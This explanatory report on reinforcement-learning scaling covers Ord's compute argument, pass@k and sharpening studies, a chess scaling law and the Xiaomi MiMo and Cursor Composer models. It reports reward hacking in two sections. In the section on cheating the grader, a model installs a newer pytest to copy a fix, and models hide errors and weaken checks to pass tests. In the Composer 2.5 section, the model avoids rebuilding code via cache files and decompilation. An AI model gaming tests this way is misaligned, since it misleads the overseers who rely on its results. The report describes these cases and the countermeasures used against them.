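Coding made up 68% of the RL tasks, so one would expect a large gain on a coding benchmark. To check whether the model had merely learned the quirks of its training software, Xiaomi ran a separate experiment with three harnesses (the programs that connect a model to files and tools) that the model had not used in training. The average score in these harnesses rose from about 50% to 66%, so much of the skill carried over.

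Before RL, both models went through midtraining on examples of agents at work and then a short stage of supervised fine-tuning. RL might affect a raw base model differently.

### Ord's argument

Over the long run, RL may take a lot of compute to improve a model. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots the score on the AIME mathematics exam against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute, the compute the model uses to answer. Increasing inference compute about a hundredfold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a similar increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

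The RL line is half as steep as the inference line, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute as in inference compute. A gain that takes 100 times more inference compute takes about 100² = 10,000 times more RL compute. Later models fit this pattern reasonably well. Between o1 and o3, ten times more RL compute gave about the same gain as three times more inference compute.

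A straight line on a logarithmic compute axis means that each additional percentage point in the score requires multiplying compute by the same factor, as Ord explained in another essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*. The line has to bend because no score can exceed 100%, so a slope measured near the middle of the curve will differ from one near either end. This has little effect on the comparison, since both of OpenAI's lines run through the middle of the scale.

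Much of the benefit of RL also comes from longer reasoning. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier model it was probably built on. At the same answer length, the newer model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from making good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. The early RL runs added perhaps 1% to the cost of training, but each answer that is 30 times longer costs the developer about 30 times as much to generate.

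RL seemed to deliver large gains for little added compute partly because it started so small. If RL uses a tenth as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.1 to 2 times the pretraining compute. The next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times, a 5.5-fold increase. In November 2025, Ord expected a further 10 to 100 times more RL to bring one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which gains would require much more compute.

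His most dramatic figure is that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. This figure is much less well supported than the comparison of slopes. He uses one rough estimate to convert pretraining compute into inference compute and another to convert inference compute into RL compute, and he assumes that both hold far outside the range anyone has measured.

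### The replies, and the evidence from 2026

Epoch AI objects that the slope for RL depends on the recipe. In the ScaleRL formula, the slope at the midpoint is proportional to (A − R₀) × B, so a recipe with a higher ceiling or greater steepness gains more from each tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI points out that ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of an older method in the same study. If OpenAI doubled its slope, 100 times more RL, rather than 10,000 times, would be worth as much as 100 times more inference. The ScaleRL runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, so this shows only that such an improvement is possible. The IsoCompute results strengthen the objection, because a run with too few attempts per problem levels off early and can make RL look less productive than it is. The 10,000-fold figure is best treated as describing OpenAI's methods in 2024 and 2025.

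Another reply is that developers can train models to reason more briefly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability generally falls 5- to 10-fold per year.

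The MiMo run gives some support to both sides. Token use generally rose along with the scores, as Ord's argument implies, even though Xiaomi penalised successful attempts that were much longer than others on the same task. But the increase depended partly on the grading. In a comparison on coding tasks alone, one version of Flash learned only from test results, and its answers got longer rapidly until many hit the length limit. The other version also learned from a grader that ranked the successful solutions by quality. Its answers got longer more slowly, and its pass rate kept improving. So new abilities still seem to cost more per answer when they first appear, but better training can limit the increase, and the same abilities cost less later.

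Developers can also reuse answers that took long reasoning to produce as training data, as DeepSeek did for R1. Some of the compute for that reasoning is then needed only once, for training, rather than for every query. In 2026, Xiaomi trained a 9-billion-parameter model on MiMo's outputs, then improved it further through RL. Reusing answers favours followers, who can learn from solutions that someone else used compute to find.

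Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models, which are trained to imitate stronger models, tend to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that training began to deteriorate once synthetic attempts outnumbered real ones by about 1.4 to 1. With synthetic environments, training did not begin to deteriorate until the ratio reached about 9.4 to 1.

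The most important objection may be that RL and inference are not always substitutes. Epoch AI notes that RL makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference, so for those tasks the gain from RL cannot be expressed as an equivalent amount of inference compute. Some expensive answers may also be worth paying for. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* gives the example of a $100,000 query that solves an open research problem where a $100 query fails. Ord is probably right that further gains from RL will require much more compute, but they could still be worth the cost.

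### One bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail grade contains very little information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), also by Ord, estimates that a model can learn up to about 3 bits from each token late in pretraining. In RL, it learns at most one bit per attempt, which happens when it passes half the time. If it passes 90% of the time, the result carries about 0.47 bits. An attempt of 10,000 tokens thus provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an attempt of a million tokens provides at most a hundredth of that.

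These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are far more useful than others. Knowing whether a repair works, for example, is more useful than knowing the exact wording of an internet comment. Developers can also make the grades more informative. On some coding tasks, Xiaomi multiplied the test result by separate scores for the quality of the solution and for how the model reached it. The model could then learn something even from a group in which every attempt passed. This kind of grading took 12.7% of the RL compute for Pro.

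### Tasks and environments

A developer with plenty of chips can still run out of useful things to train on. An agent needs an environment, which is a working copy of a code repository, website or office system, with tools and a grader. He et al. measured the effect of adding more environments, more tasks or more attempts at the same tasks, using models with up to 14 billion parameters. They defined error as the negative logarithm of the success rate and fitted a power law for each type of increase. In their main mathematics and coding experiments, doubling the number of environments cut the reducible part of the error by about 25%, compared with about 16% for doubling the tasks and only 7% for doubling the attempts.

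The order was the same in all 21 settings tested. In one comparison, two runs with the same number of tokens and FLOP ended 14 percentage points apart because their data was divided differently. Adding tasks barely helped when there were few environments.

This is compatible with the IsoCompute advice to make more attempts per problem as the budget grows, because IsoCompute kept the set of problems fixed. Without new problems, extra attempts are one of the few ways left to use more compute. A developer that can get new environments should usually do that first. He and colleagues also found that a new repository, app or website helped more than a new set of tools or rules for an old one, in the fields where they could separate the two.

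Xiaomi built coding tasks from public code changes, employees' requests and existing software, and added public collections and data licensed from vendors. It had an agent attempt each task four times, while another agent looked for tests that accepted wrong solutions or rejected right ones. For cybersecurity, it could draw on tens of thousands of confirmed bugs from OSS-Fuzz, a project that tests open-source software, but few fields have such a supply. Xiaomi has released some of its environments, so a newcomer would not have to build everything, though the price of the rest could be a serious obstacle.

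Models can also help build environments for their own training. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) starts with mathematical problems whose solutions are known, such as choosing which items to pack over several periods. A frozen copy of a model turns each problem into an interactive task, and another copy has to work out the hidden rules by acting. The second copy still had plenty of room to improve on the new tasks as the problems grew from 6 items over 5 periods to 11 items over 11 periods. The builder doesn't need to be more capable than the learner, because it has the answer in advance. This works well for problems with known solutions, but it is much less clear that it would work for running a company or writing a good novel.

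### Cheating the grader

RL reinforces whatever earns the reward, including cheating. One of Xiaomi's models, asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, installed a later release and read the fix in its source code. This is reward hacking, which raises the training score without teaching the intended skill. More RL compute can make reward hacking worse, since the model gets more chances to find a loophole and more practice at using it.

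Xiaomi removed later versions of the code from its environments, cut off network access and had a separate agent look for exploits until it could find no more. During training, the grader gave zero reward to any attempt it confirmed as cheating. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts, but that figure excludes any cheating the grader missed. Some bad habits are harder to classify. Models trained on test results alone increasingly hid errors and weakened checks to get their code through the tests, so a benchmark score can overstate the quality of the software.

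### Gains that stay in their field

Improvement in one field doesn't reliably carry over to others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tests in other fields, one model's score rose while the other's fell. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not everything else. The IsoCompute team found that even within mathematics, training only on very hard problems made a model much worse at easier ones.

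Xiaomi's scores rose in coding, office workflows, visual design and cybersecurity, but it had trained on all four. This fits Ord's expectation that RL will produce deep skill in the fields developers choose and fewer unplanned gains elsewhere.

RL is harder, but still possible, in fields without a single right answer. For open-ended design, Xiaomi used detailed scoring criteria and then had a grader compare finished designs side by side. The models improved on the company's own visual benchmark, which combines open-ended design tasks with tasks in which the model copies a given image. But the model learns to produce designs the grader rates highly, which may not be the ones users prefer. A developer in a haven could therefore make its model very good at coding for fairly little money, but would still need a new set of tasks and a grader it trusts for every other field in which it wanted to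 compete.

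## How far does the base model limit what reinforcement learning can reach?

A developer in a haven can collect more tasks and build better graders, but it may have little choice of base model. RL reinforces attempts the model already makes, so the base model could set a limit that no amount of RL can pass. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, and part of the disagreement comes from how they measure success.

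### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the chance that a model solves a task in one attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark score is an average over its problems. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A 40% of the time and B 2% of the time. After RL, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

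| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 40% | 90% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 21% | 45% |
| Average pass@8 | 57% | 50% |
| Average pass@128 | 96% | 50% |

The RL-trained model is clearly better for getting a single answer, but the base model does better if someone can make 128 attempts and tell which are correct.

RL could have this effect because the model learns nothing from B when every attempt fails. With eight attempts per problem, that happens about 85% of the time. Meanwhile, the updates from A change the same weights and can make the approach that sometimes worked on B even rarer. Researchers call it sharpening when pass@1 rises but pass@k at large k doesn't. If pass@k also rises at large k, the model has learned to solve problems that were practically out of its reach before.

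### The evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after RL, and found sharpening in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems when each model had 128 attempts per problem. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell steadily.

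A model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model could solve. Of the 25 problems that the base model answered correctly in a grade-school set, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Guessing also can't explain the coding results, because a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

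The team tried six RL algorithms, and the choice made little difference. With all six, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. This is encouraging for a developer that can't change its base model. Even if RL only makes a model more reliable at what its base can already do, these runs had used a fairly small part of that ability.

Yue and colleagues also found that one method, distillation, did extend the model's range. A model distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its own base at every k they tested.

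The paper's RL runs were small by 2026 standards, and its tasks called for a single answer rather than many steps of work in an environment. The paper suggests that larger runs, or agents that interact with an environment, might give a different result.

### The evidence for new abilities

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL could teach a model to combine skills it already had. They first taught a model a set of functions with meaningless names that transformed strings, for example by reversing or repeating them. They then hid the definitions and used RL on problems that applied one function to the output of another. The model learned combinations it had not seen, including longer chains than any in its RL training. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect. RL on single functions was not enough either, so the training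 tasks had to include some combinations.

The same experiment suggests why pass@k comparisons can mislead. According to a blog summary of *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, the starting model, given enough attempts, caught up with the RL-trained model on single functions and partly caught up on pairs, but the RL-trained model kept a large lead on chains of three or more. A test limited to problems the starting model could already solve would not have shown that lead.

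Other experiments are less consistent. In *OMEGA*, a 2025 study of mathematical reasoning, RL greatly improved separate skills, but models usually failed on problems that required two of them together, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports sudden jumps from failure to mastery on some problems that the base model had never solved. The training achieved this by first giving partial credit, which let the model learn from failed attempts, and only later switching to pass-or-fail grading. These models still failed when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, which used an artificial language of symbol-rewriting rules, found that RL-trained models solved problems the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

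There is fairly good evidence that RL can teach a model to combine steps it already knows, but much weaker evidence that it can teach a model new steps.

For long tasks, the difference between sharpening and new ability may not matter much. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all go right. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes the task about six times in a million, so even 128 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time. It has only become more reliable at steps it already knew, but in practice it can now do a task it almost never could before. It would have to learn this reliability on shorter tasks, because at first it would almost never earn a reward on the full one.

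This may help explain a result from a much larger model. Cursor tracked Composer 2's average score and its best-of-K score (the best of K attempts at the same task). The *Composer 2 Technical Report* found that both rose during RL, with no trade-off between them. Cursor concluded that RL had increased the range of problems the model could solve. If K was small, though, the result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, whose base models needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up.

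### What the base has to contain

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer the most convincing reconciliation. They trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had been trained on. RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, the range covered in pretraining. When they ran RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, pass@128 on harder problems rose by up to 42 points. The gains disappeared when the RL problems were much too hard.

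On this account, earlier studies disagreed mainly because they tested different kinds of problems. Standard mathematics and coding benchmarks resemble much of a base model's training data, so RL on them mostly makes the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. The invented string functions left more room to improve.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much exposure to a subject a base model needs in pretraining before RL can build on it. They put the same kind of arithmetic into an unfamiliar setting, much like changing a word problem about zoo animals to one about schoolteachers. When the new setting made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%, RL could not carry the skill over. At 1%, RL worked even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two. The 1% figure probably won't hold for large models and natural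 text, but the sharp difference between almost no exposure and a little is important. A developer that downloads a base model usually can't inspect the pretraining data, so it can find such gaps only by testing the model.

Ordinary benchmark scores may not reveal the limits a base model places on RL. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, fine-tuned three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on an invented form of arithmetic. One copy learned to work forwards from the start of a calculation, one learned to work backwards from the end, and the third learned both methods. Before RL, all three scored about 80%. After RL on longer problems, the forwards model levelled off at about 60% and the backwards model at about 50%, while the third learned which method suited which problem and reached at least 95%. The other two had only one method each, and the team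 saw no new method emerge during RL.

Fine-tuning before RL can also affect whether RL sharpens. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and ran RL on many checkpoints saved during pretraining. On grade-school mathematics, RL applied directly to the base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, RL still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, which left little to discover through RL.

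This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models in their mathematics experiments and still found sharpening. But they tested with many more than 32 attempts. Their base models may also have seen a good deal of worked reasoning in pretraining, as Olmo 3's base model did, which would make them less raw than the name suggests.

### A joint scaling law for pretraining and RL

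None of these experiments gives a formula for how much a better base model helps. Shen and colleagues tried to find one with their chess models. Chess suits this because software can check every move, and researchers can control exactly which games a model has seen.

The models first learned to predict moves in human chess games from Lichess. Supervised fine-tuning then taught them to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained on puzzles with RL, earning a reward only if every move in the solution was correct. The team pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. It then ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, covering four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

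Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts games it has not seen. At the same amount of RL compute, models with lower pretraining loss almost always solved more puzzles. The rank correlation between loss and puzzles solved, which is −1 when the two orderings are exactly reversed, went from −0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL to −0.99 at 10²⁰. Pretraining loss therefore predicted the models' order after a lot of RL almost exactly.

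The scaling law combines this with the rate at which RL improves the model:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the pass@1 after RL, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the RL compute. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, which the team set at 10²⁰ FLOP. At that amount the second term is zero, so f(L) is the predicted score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. The function g is the slope, meaning the change in score for each tenfold increase in RL compute. The law is a straight-line approximation to the rising part of the ScaleRL curve and does not predict where the curve levels off.

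With the team's fitted values, the first term is:

f(L) = 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85 L)

A model with a loss of 0.50 should therefore solve about 24% of medium-difficulty puzzles after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and one with a loss of 0.45 should solve about 43%. A separate, looser fit gives about 10% and 17% for the same models before RL. The gap grows from 7 percentage points to 19, so in this setting RL increases the advantage of the better base model.

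The slope rises with both the amount of pretraining data and the size of the model:

g(N, T) = a + b log₁₀ T + c log₁₀ N

In the team's fits, b was between 0.016 and 0.019, so pretraining on ten times as many tokens adds a little under 2 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Making the model ten times larger adds between 0.4 and 1.4 points. More pretraining data therefore both lowers the loss and makes later RL more productive.

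The law also estimates how much of a compute budget should go to RL. The best share is about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model first becomes the best choice, and about 28% at the budget where the 680-million-parameter model does. Splits close to the best one give nearly the same predicted score, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Unless it does more pretraining itself, a developer with an imported base can change only C, because L, N and T are fixed when it downloads the model. Whether a very large C could make up for a weak base depends on the ceiling, which the team could estimate only for its 20-million-parameter models. Ten of these, with different amounts of pretraining, had estimated ceilings ranging from 12% to 47%. If that range is roughly right, some bases would never catch up with others, however much RL they received.

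### What changed on individual puzzles

The chess experiments also support both sides of the dispute over sharpening. For larger models, RL raised pass@1 but left pass@16 nearly flat, and sometimes lowered it slightly. Using the same compute for more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than RL did.

To find out why, Shen and colleagues compared the probability of each legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly made the correct move likelier when it was already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. But it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred, and both effects became more common as the puzzles got harder. They partly cancel out in an average over many puzzles, so pass@k can stay flat even when RL has helped the model find correct moves on some puzzles and reinforced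 its mistakes on others.

The models' written reasoning improved unevenly. They considered more alternatives and proposed better moves, but they did not look further ahead and still struggled with long continuations. If language models behave similarly, RL could improve their choice of the next step sooner than their long-range planning. This is only a guess, because chess puzzles are very different from software projects.

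### Does the law hold outside chess?

Shen and colleagues checked their main results on a language model with 1 billion parameters. They pretrained it on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and saved 14 versions between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then gave each version the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. Versions with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and versions with more pretraining improved faster.

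This check is useful but limited. All 14 versions came from one training run, in which loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so the experiment can't separate the effects of loss and token count. It also tested only one model size, so it can't show whether a larger model would gain more.

The chess law was less accurate when predicting results for models larger than those it was fitted to, which is what a forecaster would most want to use it for. When the team left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. The error rose to nearly 5 points when the team predicted all the 680-million-parameter runs from smaller models. Kimi K2.5 uses almost 50 times as many parameters for each token as the largest of these models. Chess also has exact grading, a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and no need for knowledge of the world. The numbers in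 the formula, including the 20–28% for RL, therefore shouldn't be applied to frontier models. The general finding that a better-pretrained base gains more from RL is more likely to carry over.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a test of part of this question on a model of practical size. Cursor gave three copies of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open-weight coding model with about 30 billion parameters, different amounts of continued pretraining on code, then put each through the same short fine-tuning and RL run. The lower a version's loss on Cursor's own code, the higher its RL reward after a fixed number of steps. Three versions of one model are not much evidence, but this experiment is the closest to a haven's situation because Cursor lowered the loss of a model that someone else had pretrained.

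Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 over DeepSeek V3.2 as the base for Composer 2, even though DeepSeek had a lower loss on Cursor's code and was better at keeping track of edits to a file. Kimi scored higher on a test of knowledge about programming libraries, 83% against 69%, and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Cursor deliberately ignored the base models' scores on agent benchmarks, because RL can change those abilities so much that the early scores predict little.

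### What a developer can repair

A developer that can't change its base model at all should start by measuring pass@k on its own tasks, with k in the hundreds where practical. Bansal and colleagues found that the base's pass@k was a good guide to its pass@k after RL. RL will probably help if the base succeeds occasionally. If it never succeeds, the developer can try easier versions of the task or partial credit, but the base may lack something that RL can't supply.

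Continued pretraining can often fill the gap when the base model lacks knowledge or practice in one field, such as an unfamiliar programming library, a specialist vocabulary or a type of problem that barely appeared in the original data. Zhang and colleagues found that splitting a fixed amount of compute between continued pretraining and RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on their hardest problems. Supervised fine-tuning can add a missing method, as the forwards-and-backwards experiment suggests, if the developer has examples of it or a stronger model to copy.

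Bansal and colleagues found that adding 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning, to the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model increased its gain from RL on competition-style problems by much more than quadrupling its size did. The larger model still finished higher than the small model without the extra data, mainly because it started from a higher score. The researchers trained the small model from scratch with the extra data mixed in, so adding the data to a finished base model might work less well.

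There is also a limit to what more data can do for a model of a given size. A standard formula for pretraining loss, which Shen and colleagues also fitted to their chess models, is:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. A is a constant here, not the ceiling in the ScaleRL formula. More training shrinks only the last term, because reducing the middle term requires a larger model. With the exponent usually quoted for language, about 0.28, doubling the data reduces the last term by roughly 18%.

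Continued pretraining can partly get around a base model's fixed capacity by devoting more of it to one field, such as code, at some risk of making the model worse at other things. A small or ageing base is therefore much less of an obstacle to matching the frontier in one field than across many. By the same reasoning, the weaknesses that need a larger model are probably those that appear in many unrelated fields and persist after training on plenty of good data, such as patchy general knowledge or losing track of long and unfamiliar problems. No experiment here tests this directly.

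Cursor's experience is consistent with this. After continued pretraining and large-scale RL, Cursor still saw clear room to improve Composer 2's intelligence and coherence. It also noted that the model was probably smaller than proprietary models of similar ability. A developer in a haven with the same problem would have to train a larger model from scratch, as Cursor has since set out to do, or wait for someone else to release a larger base model.

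## How close to the frontier have developers come on someone else's base model?

Cursor, a coding-tool company, has probably come closest. It built Composer 2 (March 2026) and Composer 2.5 (May 2026) on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both score near the best public models on software tasks, but Cursor trained them only for coding. Two other developers who started from an imported base did well in competition mathematics but were much further behind the frontier on broader scientific knowledge.

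### A Chinese base inside an American product

When Cursor launched Composer 2 on March 19, it didn't mention that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026), the origin came out within two days, after Moonshot employees looked into the model, and Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that leaving it out was a mistake. Moonshot was happy for Cursor to build on Kimi, and said Cursor had access to it through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

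The import was legitimate, but customers had no obvious way to notice it, because a finished model doesn't come with a record of who pretrained it.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that Cursor first continued pretraining the base model, mostly on stretches of text 32,000 tokens long, then for a shorter phase at 256,000 tokens. After a brief round of fine-tuning on coding tasks, Cursor ran RL in close copies of real Cursor sessions, with the same tools that customers' agents use. When a task grew too long for the model to handle at once, the model wrote a summary and continued from it. The final reward applied to the summaries as well as the code, so training favored summaries that kept the important details.

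### How much of the gap Composer 2 closed

Cursor tested Composer 2 on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and on two public ones. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual consists of reported bugs to fix in several programming languages. On the public benchmarks, Cursor ran the other models in its own harness and also listed the scores their developers had published.

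A simple way to compare the results is to calculate how much of the distance between Kimi and the best rival Cursor covered:

share of gap closed = (Composer 2 − Kimi K2.5) / (best rival − Kimi K2.5)

| Benchmark | Source of the other models' scores | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Best rival | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | Cursor's harness | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 (GPT-5.4) | 91% |
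| Terminal-Bench | Cursor's harness | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 (GPT-5.4) | 75% |
| Terminal-Bench | their developers | 50.8 | 61.7 | 77.3 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 41% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Cursor's harness | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 (GPT-5.4) | 74% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | their developers | 73.0 | 73.7 | 77.8 (Opus 4.6) | 15% |

The answer ranges from 15% to 91%, and much of that range is due to the harness. Kimi scored eight points lower on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's harness than in Moonshot's own test. Composer 2's RL training took place entirely in Cursor's harness, so part of its apparent gain over Kimi probably comes from familiarity with the tools. That familiarity is useful to Cursor users, but it isn't an improvement in programming ability.

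Cursor's tests also lowered its rivals' scores. OpenAI's safety filters refused five of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks given to GPT-5.4, and Cursor counted them as failures. The refusals could have lowered GPT-5.4's score by up to 5.6 points. If GPT-5.4 would otherwise have solved all five, Composer 2 closed 58% of the gap in Cursor's harness rather than 75%.

The lag looks smaller when measured in time. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 roughly matched GPT-5.2, which was then three months old. On SWE-bench Multilingual, run in Cursor's harness, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was about four months old. By these measures, it was a few months behind the frontier in coding, its one field.

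### What CursorBench can show

Composer 2's best result came on a benchmark that its developer, Cursor, designed, which is a good reason for suspicion. But Cursor had sensible reasons for building its own. Public benchmarks come from open-source projects whose fixes are online, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on one, SWE-bench Verified, after finding that models could reproduce fixes from memory. Public benchmarks can also fail to show differences in ability between models. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 scored 74.9%, although the gap between them was much larger on broader tests.

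CursorBench uses tasks from the daily work of Cursor's engineers. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, and the instructions are much shorter. In one example, an engineer complains in one sentence that a program reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The logs contain misleading warnings from other services, and the real cause is a bug in the tool that converts the code before it runs.

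Cursor's test measures something closer to what customers want from a coding agent, and the result is some evidence that Composer 2 is useful in practice. It isn't enough to establish how Composer compares with its rivals, because Cursor chose the tasks, harness and grading, and trained Composer for similar work. Outsiders also can't rerun the test to check the result.

Private tasks can leak into training data too. Cursor later admitted in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an old copy of its codebase had accidentally ended up in a newer model's training data, which gave that model an advantage on CursorBench, though Cursor could not say how large. There is no sign that this happened with Composer 2, but the accident shows how easily a company's code can get into a model trained on its data.

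Sanger told Bloomberg that Composer 2 "won't help you do your taxes" and couldn't write poems. Its base model, Kimi K2.5, is general-purpose, but the technical report has no scores outside coding, so it doesn't show how much of Kimi's other ability survived Cursor's training.

### Composer 2.5

Two months later, Cursor released a better model from the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives these scores:

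| Benchmark | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.1 | 52.2 | 63.2 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 82.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 77.8 |

The two rivals' CursorBench scores are from their highest effort settings. At their default settings, both scored below Composer 2.5. Composer 2's score is lower here than in March because Cursor has since made the benchmark harder, so scores from different versions can't be compared.

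Cursor had nearly caught up on two of the benchmarks, and it scored well above Kimi's 73.0 in public bug-fixing. On Terminal-Bench, it was still 13 points behind GPT-5.5.

Cursor's Composer 2.5 did well in a test that doesn't depend on Cursor's own benchmark. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports results from Artificial Analysis, which combines three coding benchmarks in an index. Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's harness, compared with 67 for Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's own coding tool and 65 for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's, both at high effort settings. When all three models ran in Cursor's harness, Composer was ahead. At its faster and more expensive setting, Composer cost $0.44 per task, about a tenth of the $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at maximum effort.

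Some of the improvement came from harder tasks. During RL, Composer learned to solve most of its training problems, so it had little left to learn from them. Cursor therefore kept selecting and creating harder ones, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind, an agent removes a feature from a working program, Composer has to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests check the result. Composer found ways to avoid some of the rebuilding. It once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface.

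Cursor also found a way to correct single mistakes within a long attempt. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error, and still finishes the job, the mistake hardly affects the reward. The training software therefore inserts a short hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates which tokens the model prefers after reading it. It then trains the model to prefer those tokens without the hint. The rest of the attempt still gets the usual reward.

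### How much compute was Cursor's own?

Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that roughly a quarter of Composer 2's "pretraining" came from the base model, according to The Decoder. He probably meant a quarter of all training compute, because the other three-quarters included fine-tuning. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's share was 85%, which leaves 15% for the Kimi base model.

These shares allow a rough estimate in FLOP. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, then made K2.5 by continuing on about 15 trillion more, a mixture of text and images. With 32 billion active parameters, this gives:

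6 × 32 billion × 30.5 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

| | Share from Kimi | Total compute (FLOP) | Cursor's part (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | about 25% | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |

On these figures, Composer 2.5 took about twice as much compute as the usual estimate for GPT-4, and Cursor's own training used more than five times the compute that went into the base model it imported.

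Cursor hasn't said how its part of the training compute divides between continued pretraining and RL, but nearly all of it was probably RL. Each trillion tokens of continued pretraining on Kimi takes about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so even 10 trillion tokens would account for only about 6% of Cursor's part.

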